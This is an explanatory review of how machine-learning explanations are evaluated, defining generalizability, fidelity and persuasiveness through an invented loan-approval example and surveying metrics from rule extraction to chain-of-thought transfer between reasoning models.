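# Generalizability, fidelity and persuasiveness: defining and weighing three properties of machine-learning explanations

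## What are the three properties, and why are explanations hard to grade?

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a loan application into a yes or a no. The models that predict best are often the hardest to understand. A deep neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and people cannot tell from looking at them why a particular applicant was refused. Since the end of the 1980s, researchers have been building methods to explain models. An explanation is information for a person about why a model gives the outputs it does.

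*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) names three properties a good explanation should have, which are generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility (or persuasiveness). An explanation lacks generalizability if it holds only for the cases it was built from, and it lacks fidelity if it misdescribes the model. It lacks persuasiveness if it leaves its reader confused or unconvinced, which can happen even when every detail is right. The names are useful, but the properties are hard to measure.

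### Kinds of explanation

The simplest form of explanation is a rule, such as "the model refuses applicants with a missed payment". A surrogate is a simpler model *g* built to imitate the original model *f*, such as a small decision tree that copies a neural network's loan decisions. An attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input feature mattered to an output, such as 0.7 for postcode, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for age. The output here is usually a score *s(x)*, such as the model's estimate of the probability that applicant *x* will default, rather than a yes or no. A rationale is a part of the input that someone names as the reason, such as the words "two months late" in a reference letter.

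How an explanation can be graded depends on its form. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a surrogate makes predictions that can be compared with the model's, but an attribution does not. To get a prediction from an attribution, researchers commonly keep the highest-scoring features, reset the others to a baseline value, and run the model on the result.

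Yang and colleagues also classify explanations in two other ways. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single output. A built-in explanation (they say "intrinsic") comes with a model that people can read directly, while a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. A decision tree is a built-in global explanation. Their example of a built-in local explanation is attention weights, numbers inside a translation model that set how much each word of the source sentence counts at a given step. A shallow model that mimics a deep one is a post hoc global explanation, and a heatmap over the pixels of one photograph is a post hoc local one.

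### One hundred loan applicants

An invented example helps distinguish the three properties. A bank's model decides on 100 applicants. The bank knows whether each applicant has missed a payment and whether their postcode is on a list of flagged areas.

| Applicants | Missed payment | Flagged postcode | Model's decision | Outcome if the bank lends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | yes | yes | refuse | default |
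| 45 | no | no | approve | repay |
| 5 | yes | no | approve | default |
| 5 | no | yes | refuse | repay |

The model refuses exactly the 50 applicants with a flagged postcode. The 50 who default are exactly those with a missed payment. So the model is right about 90 applicants and wrong about 10.

One explanation, the missed-payment rule, is that the model refuses people for a missed payment. Another, the postcode rule, is that it refuses them for their postcode. The missed-payment rule correctly predicts the model's decision for 90 applicants, and the postcode rule does so for all 100. For predicting who will default, the missed-payment rule is correct for all 100 and the postcode rule for 90. Suppose also that the bank shows both rules to ten loan officers, and that eight accept the missed-payment rule while three accept the postcode rule. That split is assumed, like everything else in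 the example, but it is plausible because loan officers expect missed payments to matter.

The missed-payment rule fits real outcomes better and is more persuasive to the officers, but it is false as an account of how the model decides. In the ten cases where the two features point to different decisions, the model never follows the missed payment. Five of the people it refuses have a clean record, so a bank that gave them this explanation would be telling them something false about their file.

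### No answer key

A model's predictions are easier to grade than its explanations. A bank can check predictions about loan applicants after a few years by counting who repaid. But real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, and only simulated data can supply something resembling it.

Explanations are hard to grade because an answer key would have to record how the model really arrived at each output, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying VXAI*. Anyone who had that record would hardly need an explanation method. The loan example avoids this problem only because it is invented, so the table fixes what the model does before anyone explains it. Researchers can do the same with synthetic data or with models simple enough to read, but then they aren't testing the method where people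 need it.

Having people write the answer key is an obvious substitute, but Dembinsky and colleagues list several problems with it. Annotators mark the region of a photograph or the words of a text that ought to matter, and the explanation earns points for overlap. A model's reasons may differ from a person's, so a truthful explanation of a model with odd reasons gets a low score. If the object is usually in the middle of the picture, a method that always highlights the middle can score well without using the model. And if the model relies on the background, an explanation that reveals this loses points. In the bank example, loan officers who wrote the key would put "missed payment" beside the refusals, and the false rule would get full marks.

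Judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible has the same defect. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights the bird. The model may rely on sensible features and the heatmap may be accurate, or the model may rely on something silly and the heatmap may be wrong. If the heatmap highlights the branch instead, either the model relies on the branch or the heatmap method has failed, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture alone. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a viewer who goes by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four cases.

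People want explanations for different purposes, so even a perfect record of the model's reasoning would not settle how good an explanation is. Yang and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may prefer a detailed explanation for safety, while the driver has time only for a short one. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again and needs a list without false entries, since they may act on any of them. The scientist, who is searching a model of protein interactions for new discoveries, can use background knowledge to weed out false entries and would rather have those than a missing one. The kind of list that suits the applicant could therefore be a poor one for the scientist, even if both lists describe their models equally well.

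### The 2019 definitions

With no key to mark against, Yang and colleagues proposed to grade an explanation by its properties. They give four definitions, all in words.

Generalizability (Definition 1) is how well the "knowledge and guidance" in an explanation generalizes. Fidelity (Definition 2) is how faithful an explanation is to the system it explains. Persuasibility (Definition 3) is how useful an explanation is to human users, and is treated as the measure of their "subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility". The paper adds that comparisons of persuasibility only make sense for the same users on the same task. The evaluation problem (Definition 4) is to assess an explanation's quality, where high quality means large values of all three properties.

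They also arrange the properties in tiers. They put generalizability at the base because people cannot decide accurately with an explanation that does not carry over to their cases. Fidelity comes next, because people then want to know whether they can rely on the explanation and, through it, whether to trust the system. Persuasibility is at the top, where explanations affect people. Developers are said to care mostly about generalizability and fidelity, and end users mostly about persuasibility. An overall grade combines the tiers, for example in a weighted sum.

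The assignment of audiences looks doubtful in the bank example. A refused applicant is clearly an end user, but needs the real reason for the refusal, which is a matter of fidelity, and eight loan officers' approval of the explanation doesn't provide it.

The definitions contain no formulas, and each leaves something undecided. Definition 2 explains fidelity as faithfulness, which is a synonym, and doesn't specify whether an explanation has to match the model's outputs or the process behind them. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues speak of capturing the decision-making process, but the tests they review for surrogates compare how well the surrogate and the original model predict. An explanation can match the outputs without matching the process. For example, the postcode rule matches all 100 decisions, but the model might be using another feature that is correlated with postcode.

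Definition 1 has a larger gap because it does not say what an explanation should generalize to. The practice that Yang and colleagues review suggests real-world outcomes, since researchers run a decision tree, a set of rules or a surrogate on held-out test data and count how often it predicts the true label. Under that reading, the missed-payment rule generalizes perfectly. But the "knowledge" in an explanation could equally be knowledge about the model, which would be checked against the model's decisions on new applicants. Under that reading, the postcode rule gets the perfect score instead, on the same hundred people. Existing practice offers little guidance for local explanations, since a heatmap of one photograph is not a predictor that anyone can run on the next.

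Definition 3 puts usefulness, satisfaction and comprehension under one name. A loan officer can easily understand the postcode rule, which has a single condition, and still dislike it. A regulator looking for discrimination would find it extremely useful but probably not satisfying. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that users' satisfaction with explanations depended largely on their response time and had no clear relation to accuracy, which is evidence against combining the three. They also count the overlap between a highlighted region and an annotator's box around the object as a test of persuasibility. This overlap measures agreement with the annotator, or plausibility, and can be high even if no user understands, likes or uses the explanation. They do warn that pursuing satisfaction too hard can lead to explanations that persuade people instead of describing the system.

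### Older names for the same things

The scheme has precursors in 1990s research on rule extraction, the translation of a trained neural network into rules or a decision tree that a person can read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik did this with an algorithm called TREPAN. It labels the training examples with the network's own answers and grows a tree to reproduce them. Where there are too few examples, it generates artificial ones and queries the network about those too. At each step it expands the branch with the most potential to increase the tree's agreement with the network.

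They judged the resulting trees by three criteria. Accuracy was the percentage of test examples that the tree classified correctly. Fidelity was the percentage on which the tree and the network agreed. The third was comprehensibility, which they considered problematic to measure, so they counted the nodes and symbols in the tree and took the count as a stand-in. (They also capped every tree at 15 internal nodes.)

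On a heart-disease data set, the networks were right on 84.5% of test cases and the trees extracted from them on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data were right on only 71.0%. For promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the extracted trees had an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of 85.7%. Oddly, they matched the correct answers slightly more often than they matched the networks they were supposed to describe, a milder form of the problem with the missed-payment rule.

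Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, uses "generalization" to mean predictive accuracy, which is probably where the 2019 property got its name. But Craven defines rule extraction as producing a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour, and this definition doesn't require the description to be accurate about the world.

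By then Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had published, in 1995, what became the standard list of criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports the list and writes fidelity and accuracy as formulas. With *g* for the extracted rules, *f* for the network, *h(x)* for the correct answer on input *x*, and probabilities over the test set, they are

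$$\text{fidelity}(g) = 1 - \Pr[g(x) \neq f(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = 1 - \Pr[g(x) \neq h(x)]$$

The two measures conflict when the model is wrong about an applicant. The rules can match either the model's prediction or the true outcome for that applicant, so they lose a point on the other measure. The bank has ten such applicants, who account for the whole difference between the missed-payment rule and the postcode rule.

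Zhou concludes that people had been confusing two goals. Those using a network as a step towards an accurate, readable system should drop fidelity as a criterion. Those trying to understand how the network works should drop accuracy, and should not even welcome rules that outperform the network, because such rules cannot explain how it works. Definition 4, written fifteen years later, again requires large values of both fidelity and accuracy.

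Murdoch, Singh and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme earlier in 2019, in *Interpretable machine learning*. In their scheme, predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation objectively captures what the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

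Descriptive accuracy in this list corresponds to fidelity in the list of Yang and colleagues, but the other pairs match less closely. Relevancy resembles persuasibility, except that it doesn't require an explanation to satisfy its whole audience. In Murdoch and colleagues' genomics example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of one model, but the interpretations should still be consistent with each other.

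Predictive accuracy is a property of the model, not of the explanation. The bank's model scores 90 out of 100 however it is explained. The missed-payment rule's perfect record on defaults therefore does not count in its favor here. The rule is the less accurate description of the model, scoring 90 against 100, and that seems the better verdict. Generalizability and predictive accuracy coincide when the explanation is the model, as with a decision tree, but Yang and colleagues say that the two need not be equal otherwise.

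### Where grading stands in 2026

The fullest inventory of measures so far is the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which appeared in January 2026. They looked for original measures of explanation quality that work without human participants. Out of 1,459 papers they kept 362 that proposed one, and they sorted the proposals into 41 groups of metrics. They then asked which of seven qualities each group measures:

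- parsimony, or brevity
- plausibility, the fit with human expectations
- coverage, meaning that every case gets an explanation
- fidelity
- continuity, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency, meaning that repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency, which is mostly a matter of computing time

Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 measure fidelity directly and three more measure it in part, while 12 measure plausibility. Even so, Dembinsky and colleagues find no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity, and few metrics of any kind come with a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one. They did not run the metrics against each other, so their review cannot show which ones would agree on the same explanation. The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with an answer key, which comes from either synthetic data or human annotators.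 The reviewers say that comparisons with human annotations tend to measure plausibility.

Inconsistent terminology also makes explanations hard to grade. Subhash and colleagues report that some papers use "stability", or even "fidelity", for what others call robustness. They sort the formulas they collected into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

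Fidelity is the only one of the three names from 2019 that both surveys still use. Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately leave out accuracy because they study how well explanations describe a model that people cannot read, and comparing an explanation with the true labels makes sense only for certain kinds, such as surrogates. They also set aside studies with human participants, so they use brevity and plausibility as proxies for persuasiveness. They still regard human studies as the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help anyone.

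The order of importance has also changed. Dembinsky and colleagues treat fidelity as the foundation, since an explanation that need not be correct or complete could be arbitrary. Brevity and plausibility come afterwards. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* also emphasizes fidelity, arguing that an explanation with low fidelity is useless for explaining the model, whereas low accuracy can be fine if the model itself is inaccurate and the aim is to explain what it does.

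The bank example supports these points. A developer who starts from the base tier of 2019, checking generalizability against actual defaults, first finds the missed-payment rule, which scores perfectly. Only at the next tier does the developer learn that this rule gets ten of the model's decisions wrong. A developer who starts with fidelity finds the postcode rule immediately. Its ten errors against actual defaults are the model's own mistakes: five refusals of people who would have repaid and five loans to people who will not. The missed-payment rule predicts defaults accurately but reveals none of these mistakes.

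## What does it mean for an explanation to generalize?

Yang and colleagues did not specify what an explanation should generalize to, and researchers who use the word "generalize" test three different things. In the formulas below, *D* is the population that new cases come from and *y* is the true outcome of case *x*.

- An explanation has *world accuracy* if it predicts true outcomes on new data. For a rule or surrogate *g*, this is the accuracy in Zhou's formulas, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[g(x)=y]$.
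- It has *model match* if a surrogate built from some inputs still reproduces the model's score on others, so that $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[(s(x)-g(x))^2]$ is small for inputs outside the original sample.
- It has *transfer* if it leads different readers to the same answer. If $a_i(x,z)$ is reader *i*'s answer to problem *x* after seeing explanation *z*, this is $\Pr[a_i(x,z)=a_j(x,z)]$ for two readers *i* and *j*.

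In the loan example, the missed-payment rule has perfect world accuracy but imperfect model match. Anyone who reports that an explanation "generalizes" therefore needs to say what they checked it against.

### Accuracy about the world

Researchers can test world accuracy only for explanations that make predictions. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) presents one such explanation, the decision set, which is an unordered collection of if-then rules. For example, a rule might predict lung cancer for a smoker aged 50 or more with a respiratory illness. Each rule applies independently, so a person can read one without keeping the others in mind. If a case fits no rule, the set predicts the most common class, and if a case fits several, it uses the rule that performed best on the training data. Between 14% and 22% of cases needed one of these two fallbacks.

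The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which for two classes is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On the 100 loan applicants, the missed-payment rule has an AUC of 1 for defaults and the postcode rule has 0.9. Computing an AUC requires a confidence score for each case, which a rule doesn't supply by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the precision of the rule that decided the case, which is the share of the cases it puts in a class that really belong there. They computed an AUC for each class and averaged them.

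In tests on data from three groups, decision sets had AUCs of 0.70 for 86,152 defendants released on bail, 0.75 for 21,713 school students and 0.61 for 150,743 patients, always on cases that the rules had not been learned from. A random forest of 50 decision trees, which is much harder to read, got 0.71, 0.77 and 0.64. Because a decision set is its own explanation, its AUCs measure the model and the explanation together.

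A surrogate can be trained to predict one target and scored on another. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on the records of 398 intensive-care patients with respiratory failure, 80 of whom died within 60 days. For each network, they then trained a "student" made of up to 100 small decision trees. The student used the same patient records to predict the network's estimated probability of death, rather than whether the patient died. They scored both student and network by AUC on actual deaths.

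The student of a plain feed-forward network reached 0.757, compared with 0.729 for the network itself and 0.723 for the same kind of trees trained directly on the deaths. The student of an LSTM, a network that reads the daily measurements in order, reached 0.767, compared with 0.773 for its teacher. There were few patients, and these gaps are small relative to the standard deviations across test runs, which were between 0.06 and 0.08, so we can't confidently conclude that the first student beat its teacher.

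Even a large gap would be little evidence of whether the student explains the network, because the AUC doesn't measure whether the two agree on each patient. Two predictors that are each right about 90 people out of 100 can disagree about 20 of them if their mistakes fall on different people. The students also weighted features differently. The feed-forward network's student gave the most weight to average airway pressure on day 1, while the LSTM's student gave the most to a change in how well the lungs were taking up oxygen. Their AUCs were only 0.01 apart, so the score would not help a doctor choose between these two accounts of who is likely to die.

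Local explanations are harder to test in this way. Many make no predictions, and Yang and colleagues add that each contains only a fragment of what the model has learned, so testing it on the whole population would be unfair. They suggest building a small classifier that incorporates the local explanation and testing it on suitably chosen cases, or training a separate classifier on the local explanations together with simulated data. Neither was an established method in 2019. The first suggestion turns a local explanation into something that makes predictions, which can be compared with the model's predictions instead of real outcomes.

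### Matching the model on unseen inputs

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, ask how well local surrogates match the model on inputs that played no part in building them. They start from an existing measure called neighborhood fidelity. Take an applicant *x* whose explanation is a simple function $g_x$, such as a weighted sum of features, and let $N_x$ be a distribution over inputs near *x*. At a neighbor *x′*, the surrogate's squared error is $(s(x')-g_x(x'))^2$. Averaging over the neighbors of *x*, and then over all applicants, gives

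$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(s(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big]$$

Despite its name, this is an error, so lower is better.

Mirrored neighborhood fidelity swaps the roles of the two points. Now *x* is the input to predict, and *x′* is a nearby input whose explanation does the predicting:

$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x^{\text{mir}}}\big[(s(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

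Suppose Ana has applied for a loan. Neighborhood fidelity tests the explanation generated for her on similar applicants, who are usually made up by adding random noise to her file. Mirrored neighborhood fidelity tests the explanations generated for similar applicants on Ana, a real applicant.

This matters when the noise produces inputs that never occur. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model's score is $x_1-\beta x_1x_2^2$, but every real input has $x_2=0$, so on real data the score is just $x_1$. Adding standard Gaussian noise to both features around the origin and fitting a linear surrogate gives $x_1$ a weight of $1-\beta$. With $\beta=10$ that is −9, so a reader would conclude that the score falls steeply as $x_1$ rises, although on real inputs the score rises with $x_1$. A surrogate that minimizes the mirrored error uses only real inputs and gets the correct weight, 1.

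The mirrored version doesn't identify which features the model depends on, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$ in real data, then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1+2x_3$ are all perfect surrogates by this measure, even though the model uses only $x_1$. Li and colleagues also warn that for rare inputs, the explanation may mostly reflect how the model treats more common cases some distance away. That could be a serious problem in diagnosing rare diseases.

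#### The bound

How well a surrogate's fit carries over to new inputs depends on where its data came from. LIME, a popular method, generates inputs near *x* and scores them with the model. Users can generate as many as they like, so they can always check the surrogate on new ones. Other methods, such as MAPLE, are designed to follow the real distribution of the data. They reuse one finite sample of real inputs for every explanation, giving more weight to points near the case being explained. These surrogates can overfit, matching chance patterns in the sample and fitting other inputs less well.

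Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse. For a fixed model and a random sample *S* of *m* inputs, with high probability,

$$\text{MNF on unseen inputs} \;\le\; \text{MNF on the sample} \;+\; O\big(\rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S\,\ln m\big)$$

$\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions that serve as surrogates. It measures how closely they can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the sample, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The new quantity is $\rho_S$, the disjointedness factor, which measures how little the neighborhoods overlap. If $p_i$ is the probability density of the neighborhood around the *i*-th sample point,

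$$\rho_S=\int\sqrt{\tfrac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(x')^2}\;dx'$$

If all the neighborhoods are identical, the square root is their common density, which integrates to 1. If no two overlap, only one $p_i$ is above zero at any point, and the square root there is $p_i/\sqrt m$. Each of the *m* neighborhoods then contributes $1/\sqrt m$ to the integral, for a total of $\sqrt m$. In all other cases, the integral is between 1 and $\sqrt m$.

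Li and colleagues work out a simple intermediate case, in which every neighborhood is uniform and every point lies in the same number of neighborhoods. Suppose there are *m* = 10,000 sample points, each neighborhood holds 1% of the data, and the input space consists of a very large number *M* of equally likely points. Each neighborhood covers *M*/100 points and gives each a probability of 100/*M*. Each point lies in 1% of the neighborhoods, so its squared probability, averaged over all neighborhoods, is 0.01 × (100/*M*)² = 100/*M*². The square root is 10/*M*, and adding this up over *M* points gives a factor of 10. If the neighborhoods were disjoint, the factor would be $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$.

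In general, the factor in this setting is one over the square root of the share of data in each neighborhood:

| Share of data in each neighborhood | Sample points in it (of 10,000) | Disjointedness factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 2 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

With the complexity at about $1/\sqrt m=0.01$, the product $\rho_S\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is about 0.1 for the 1% neighborhoods and 1 for disjoint ones. The bound also multiplies this product by $\ln m$, which is about 9 here, and by constants, so it does not yet give a useful guarantee. It is more informative about how the penalty changes as the sample grows. If each neighborhood keeps holding 1% of the data, the factor stays at 10 while the complexity shrinks, so the penalty goes to zero, but if the neighborhoods stay disjoint, the factor grows as fast as the complexity shrinks, and more data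 does not reduce the penalty.

#### Wide and narrow neighborhoods

The table also shows why surrogates fitted to wider neighborhoods generalize better. At 0.01%, each surrogate is fitted to about one applicant, so it can match that applicant exactly and still be useless for the next. At 25%, it is fitted to 2,500 applicants, and their individual differences mostly average out.

But a wide neighborhood is harder to fit. A linear surrogate may follow the model closely among people with similar incomes and debts, but if it has to cover a quarter of all applicants, it will miss the curves in the model's behavior. Widening the neighborhood therefore raises the first term of the bound, the error on the sample, while lowering the second. The best width depends on how curved the model is. Li and colleagues advise against shrinking neighborhoods too far if the explanations are meant to predict the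 model at unseen points.

Their experiments mostly agree with this. They trained neural networks on several regression data sets from the UCI collection, a public repository, and explained them with linear surrogates built from half of the original test data. Error was higher on the held-out half, but on most data sets the gap narrowed as the neighborhoods widened. Error on the half used to build the surrogates rose steadily with width, while error on the held-out half fell over part of the range. At some widths, the disjointedness factor grew only as about $m^{0.2}$, well below the worst case of $m^{0.5}$, without a sharp rise in error.

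These data sets had few features. Li and colleagues say that for images the usual neighborhoods barely overlap, which makes the bound trivial. The bound concerns the average over all explanations, so a particular applicant's explanation could be much worse. It also covers the mirrored error, whereas MAPLE minimizes an error based on the unmirrored one, so the bound applies to existing methods only indirectly.

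The penalty for narrow neighborhoods comes from reusing one sample. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) studies the case in which anyone can generate neighbors freely and have the model score them. Its surrogates are weighted sums of at most *k* yes-or-no features that reproduce the model's score exactly at *x*. If a solver finds the best such surrogate for the sampled neighbors, the number of neighbors needed for a given guarantee depends on *k*, the desired precision and (weakly) the total number of features, but not on how tightly the neighbors cluster around *x*. The paper's faster, approximate algorithm does need more neighbors when they cluster more tightly. Free sampling thus removes most of the statistical problem, but it brings back the made-up inputs that the mirrored measure was meant to avoid.

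### The same bank in another city

The bound assumes that unseen inputs come from the same population as the sample. In the loan example, this would no longer hold if the bank opened in a second city, where living in a flagged area has nothing to do with missing payments. Suppose that 25 of the next 100 applicants there fall into each of the four groups. The model and the link between missed payments and default are unchanged.

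| Out of 100 applicants | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-payment rule predicts the model's decision | 90 | 50 |
| Missed-payment rule predicts the outcome | 100 | 100 |
| Postcode rule predicts the model's decision | 100 | 100 |
| Postcode rule predicts the outcome | 90 | 50 |

The missed-payment rule still predicts every default in the new city, so it generalizes perfectly by world accuracy. But it now predicts the model's outputs no better than chance. It matched the model in the first city only because 90 of the 100 applicants there had either both features or neither, and only 50 do in the second city. The postcode rule still describes the model's predictions correctly, including the wrong ones the model now makes for half of its applicants.

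Testing the missed-payment rule on more applicants from the first city would not have revealed the problem, because the rule would have matched the model's decisions on about 90% of them too. The bank could have found the problem by inventing an applicant with a missed payment and an unflagged postcode, whom the model would have approved, contrary to the rule. Invented inputs can mislead when the model will never be used on anything like them, as in the example with $x_2=0$, but the next city has real applicants like this one.

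*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a real case of this kind. A neural network was trained on California housing data, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate imitated the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth of areas. In the poorest tenth, its fidelity score fell to 0.289 because the network was highly nonlinear there. A surrogate's fidelity can therefore hold up in one new population but not in another, and a single overall fidelity score would hide the difference.

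### Leading other readers to the same answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought, a text working through the problem, before they answer. The text looks like an explanation, but no one can run it on new inputs as they would a function. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) therefore tests the text by giving it to other models. The paper argues that if the text captures something about the problem and not just one model's habits, it should lead other models to the same answer.

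They used five open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. One benchmark was MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical value, and they drew 100 problems from it. On each problem they replaced a model's own chain of thought with one from elsewhere and recorded its answer. To stop the models from simply copying, they first had another language model delete any sentence that stated the answer. They also tried an ensemble method, in which several models propose the next sentence and another keeps the one it finds least surprising. Their measure, consistency, is in effect the share of model pairs that give the same answer:

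$$\text{consistency}=\operatorname*{average}_{x,\;i<j}\;\mathbf 1\big[a_i(x,z)=a_j(x,z)\big]$$

Shared reasoning raised consistency on MedCalc-Bench from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On the other benchmark, where a model must infer an instruction from five examples, consistency rose from 54% to 62%.

Accuracy rose much less, from an average of 29% on MedCalc-Bench problems when the five models had no reasoning text to 40% with the best shared reasoning. Two models can agree on a right answer only if both are right, so right answers can account for at most about 40 of the 66 points of agreement. In at least a quarter of all comparisons, the two models must have given the same wrong answer. Pal and colleagues count these cases as successful generalization too, because the explanation led both models to the same answer.

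They also asked fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate chains of thought from four sources for clarity, ease of following, and confidence in having understood them, and to rank them from most to least understandable. Sources whose reasoning produced more consistency between models tended to get better ratings, and consistency tracked the ratings more closely than accuracy did. With only four sources, this is weak evidence of a trend. The participants also judged the texts without using them to do the task, because many lacked the medical knowledge it required.

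#### Generalization or persuasion?

Consistency has a weakness as a measure of generalization: any rule clear enough to follow scores perfectly, whether or not it is true. If ten of the loan officers apply the missed-payment rule to the 100 applicants, they will agree on every one. They will also agree on every one if they all apply the postcode rule, or a rule that refuses everybody born in March. Consistency can't be used to distinguish a true explanation from a false one unless readers sometimes refuse to follow the explanation they are given.

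Pal and colleagues' results suggest that models often go along with flawed reasoning they are given. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the MedCalc-Bench problems right with no reasoning text, but only 24% when it had to use the reasoning of the smallest model, which scored 14% on its own. A model that checked the reasoning and fell back on its own judgment should not have lost so much accuracy. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark can also make a model's reasoning produce more consistent answers among the models that read it without making those answers more accurate. After this training, the reasoning of one small DeepSeek model raised its readers' consistency from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 30% before and 29% after. A Llama model's reasoning improved on both measures.

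There is better evidence that readers can use the content of a chain of thought. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning of stronger models into ten pieces and gave weaker models the first piece, then the first two, and so on. Depending on the condition, the weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first. Unlike Pal and colleagues, they left the answers in the reasoning, so they could see whether the weaker model began answering correctly before or after the answer appeared.

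On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, models that had to answer immediately mostly copied. In 94.5% of cases, they first got the problem right only once the text contained the answer. When models could continue the reasoning, in 88% of cases they first got the problem right before the answer appeared. They seem to have used the unfinished argument, although they solve between 16% and 46% of the problems unaided, so the text doesn't account for all of their success. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, much of the success came from what the models already knew. A transfer score can therefore reflect copying, continuing an argument or prior knowledge, and only continuing the argument is much of a sign that the explanation generalizes.

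The choice of readers also matters. *CoT-X* (2025) reports that reasoning transfers better between models of the same family than across families, and that transfer between two families can work better in one direction than the other. Agreement among models of the same family may therefore reflect a shared style or bias. Pal and colleagues say their measure could fail to predict how people respond when models share a bias.

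Consistency alone is closer to a measure of persuasion, because it shows how strongly an explanation steers the models that read it. This is worth knowing, since an explanation that nobody else can follow is of little use to science. But consistency is evidence that the explanation captures something about the problem only if accuracy also improves, preferably across models from different families and with the answer removed from the explanation.

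Even then, the evidence would be about the problem, not about why any model gives its answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification benchmarks and found that models with similar predictions can differ sharply in which parts of the input cause them. An explanation that is true of one model may therefore be false of another that gives nearly all the same answers.

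## How is fidelity to a model's outputs measured?

Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its predictions with the model's. For an attribution or a rationale, they instead change the input and check whether the model's score responds as the explanation implies.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use Zhou's formula for fidelity. For scores, they usually report a typical error or $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

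$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_x (s(x)-g(x))^2}{\sum_x (s(x)-\bar s)^2}$$

where $\bar s$ is the model's average score. A perfect copy gets 1, and a surrogate that gives everyone the average gets 0.

Surrogates can now match a model's outputs very closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could only query the clinical models wrote surrogates with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976. Their log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*) were off by 0.126 on average. An error of that size is about three percentage points for a patient at 50% risk, and less for patients at higher or lower risk.

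Average fidelity can be high even when a surrogate is wrong about the cases that matter most. If a bank's model refuses 5 applicants in 100, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model on 95% of them but is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are what people want explained. Dembinsky and colleagues list studies that deal with this by computing fidelity separately for each class. *Faithful to What?* reports a related problem, in which some surrogates imitated a neural network closely but predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behavior that they missed included what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

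Measured fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to compare the surrogate with the model. For local surrogates, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures the typical error on 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius of the case being explained. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts surrogates that agree with the model on a finite set of points with surrogates that are forced to equal it on every possible input, or at least on every plausible one. The postcode rule has only the first kind of agreement with the bank's model, so the two could still disagree on applicant 101.

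Two models can also give similar outputs even when different parts of the input drive them, as *Surrogate Fidelity* found for language models. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the median squared correlation of the log-odds between pairs of its eleven models was 0.718. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared how much each model's log-odds changed, the median fell to 0.451. Even the first figure overstates how closely the models agree. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when questions were separated by their right answer, so much of the agreement came from both models distinguishing yes from no. These models were not built to imitate each other, and a purpose-built surrogate might better match what drives another model's outputs, but its $R^2$ on those outputs alone would not show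 whether it did.

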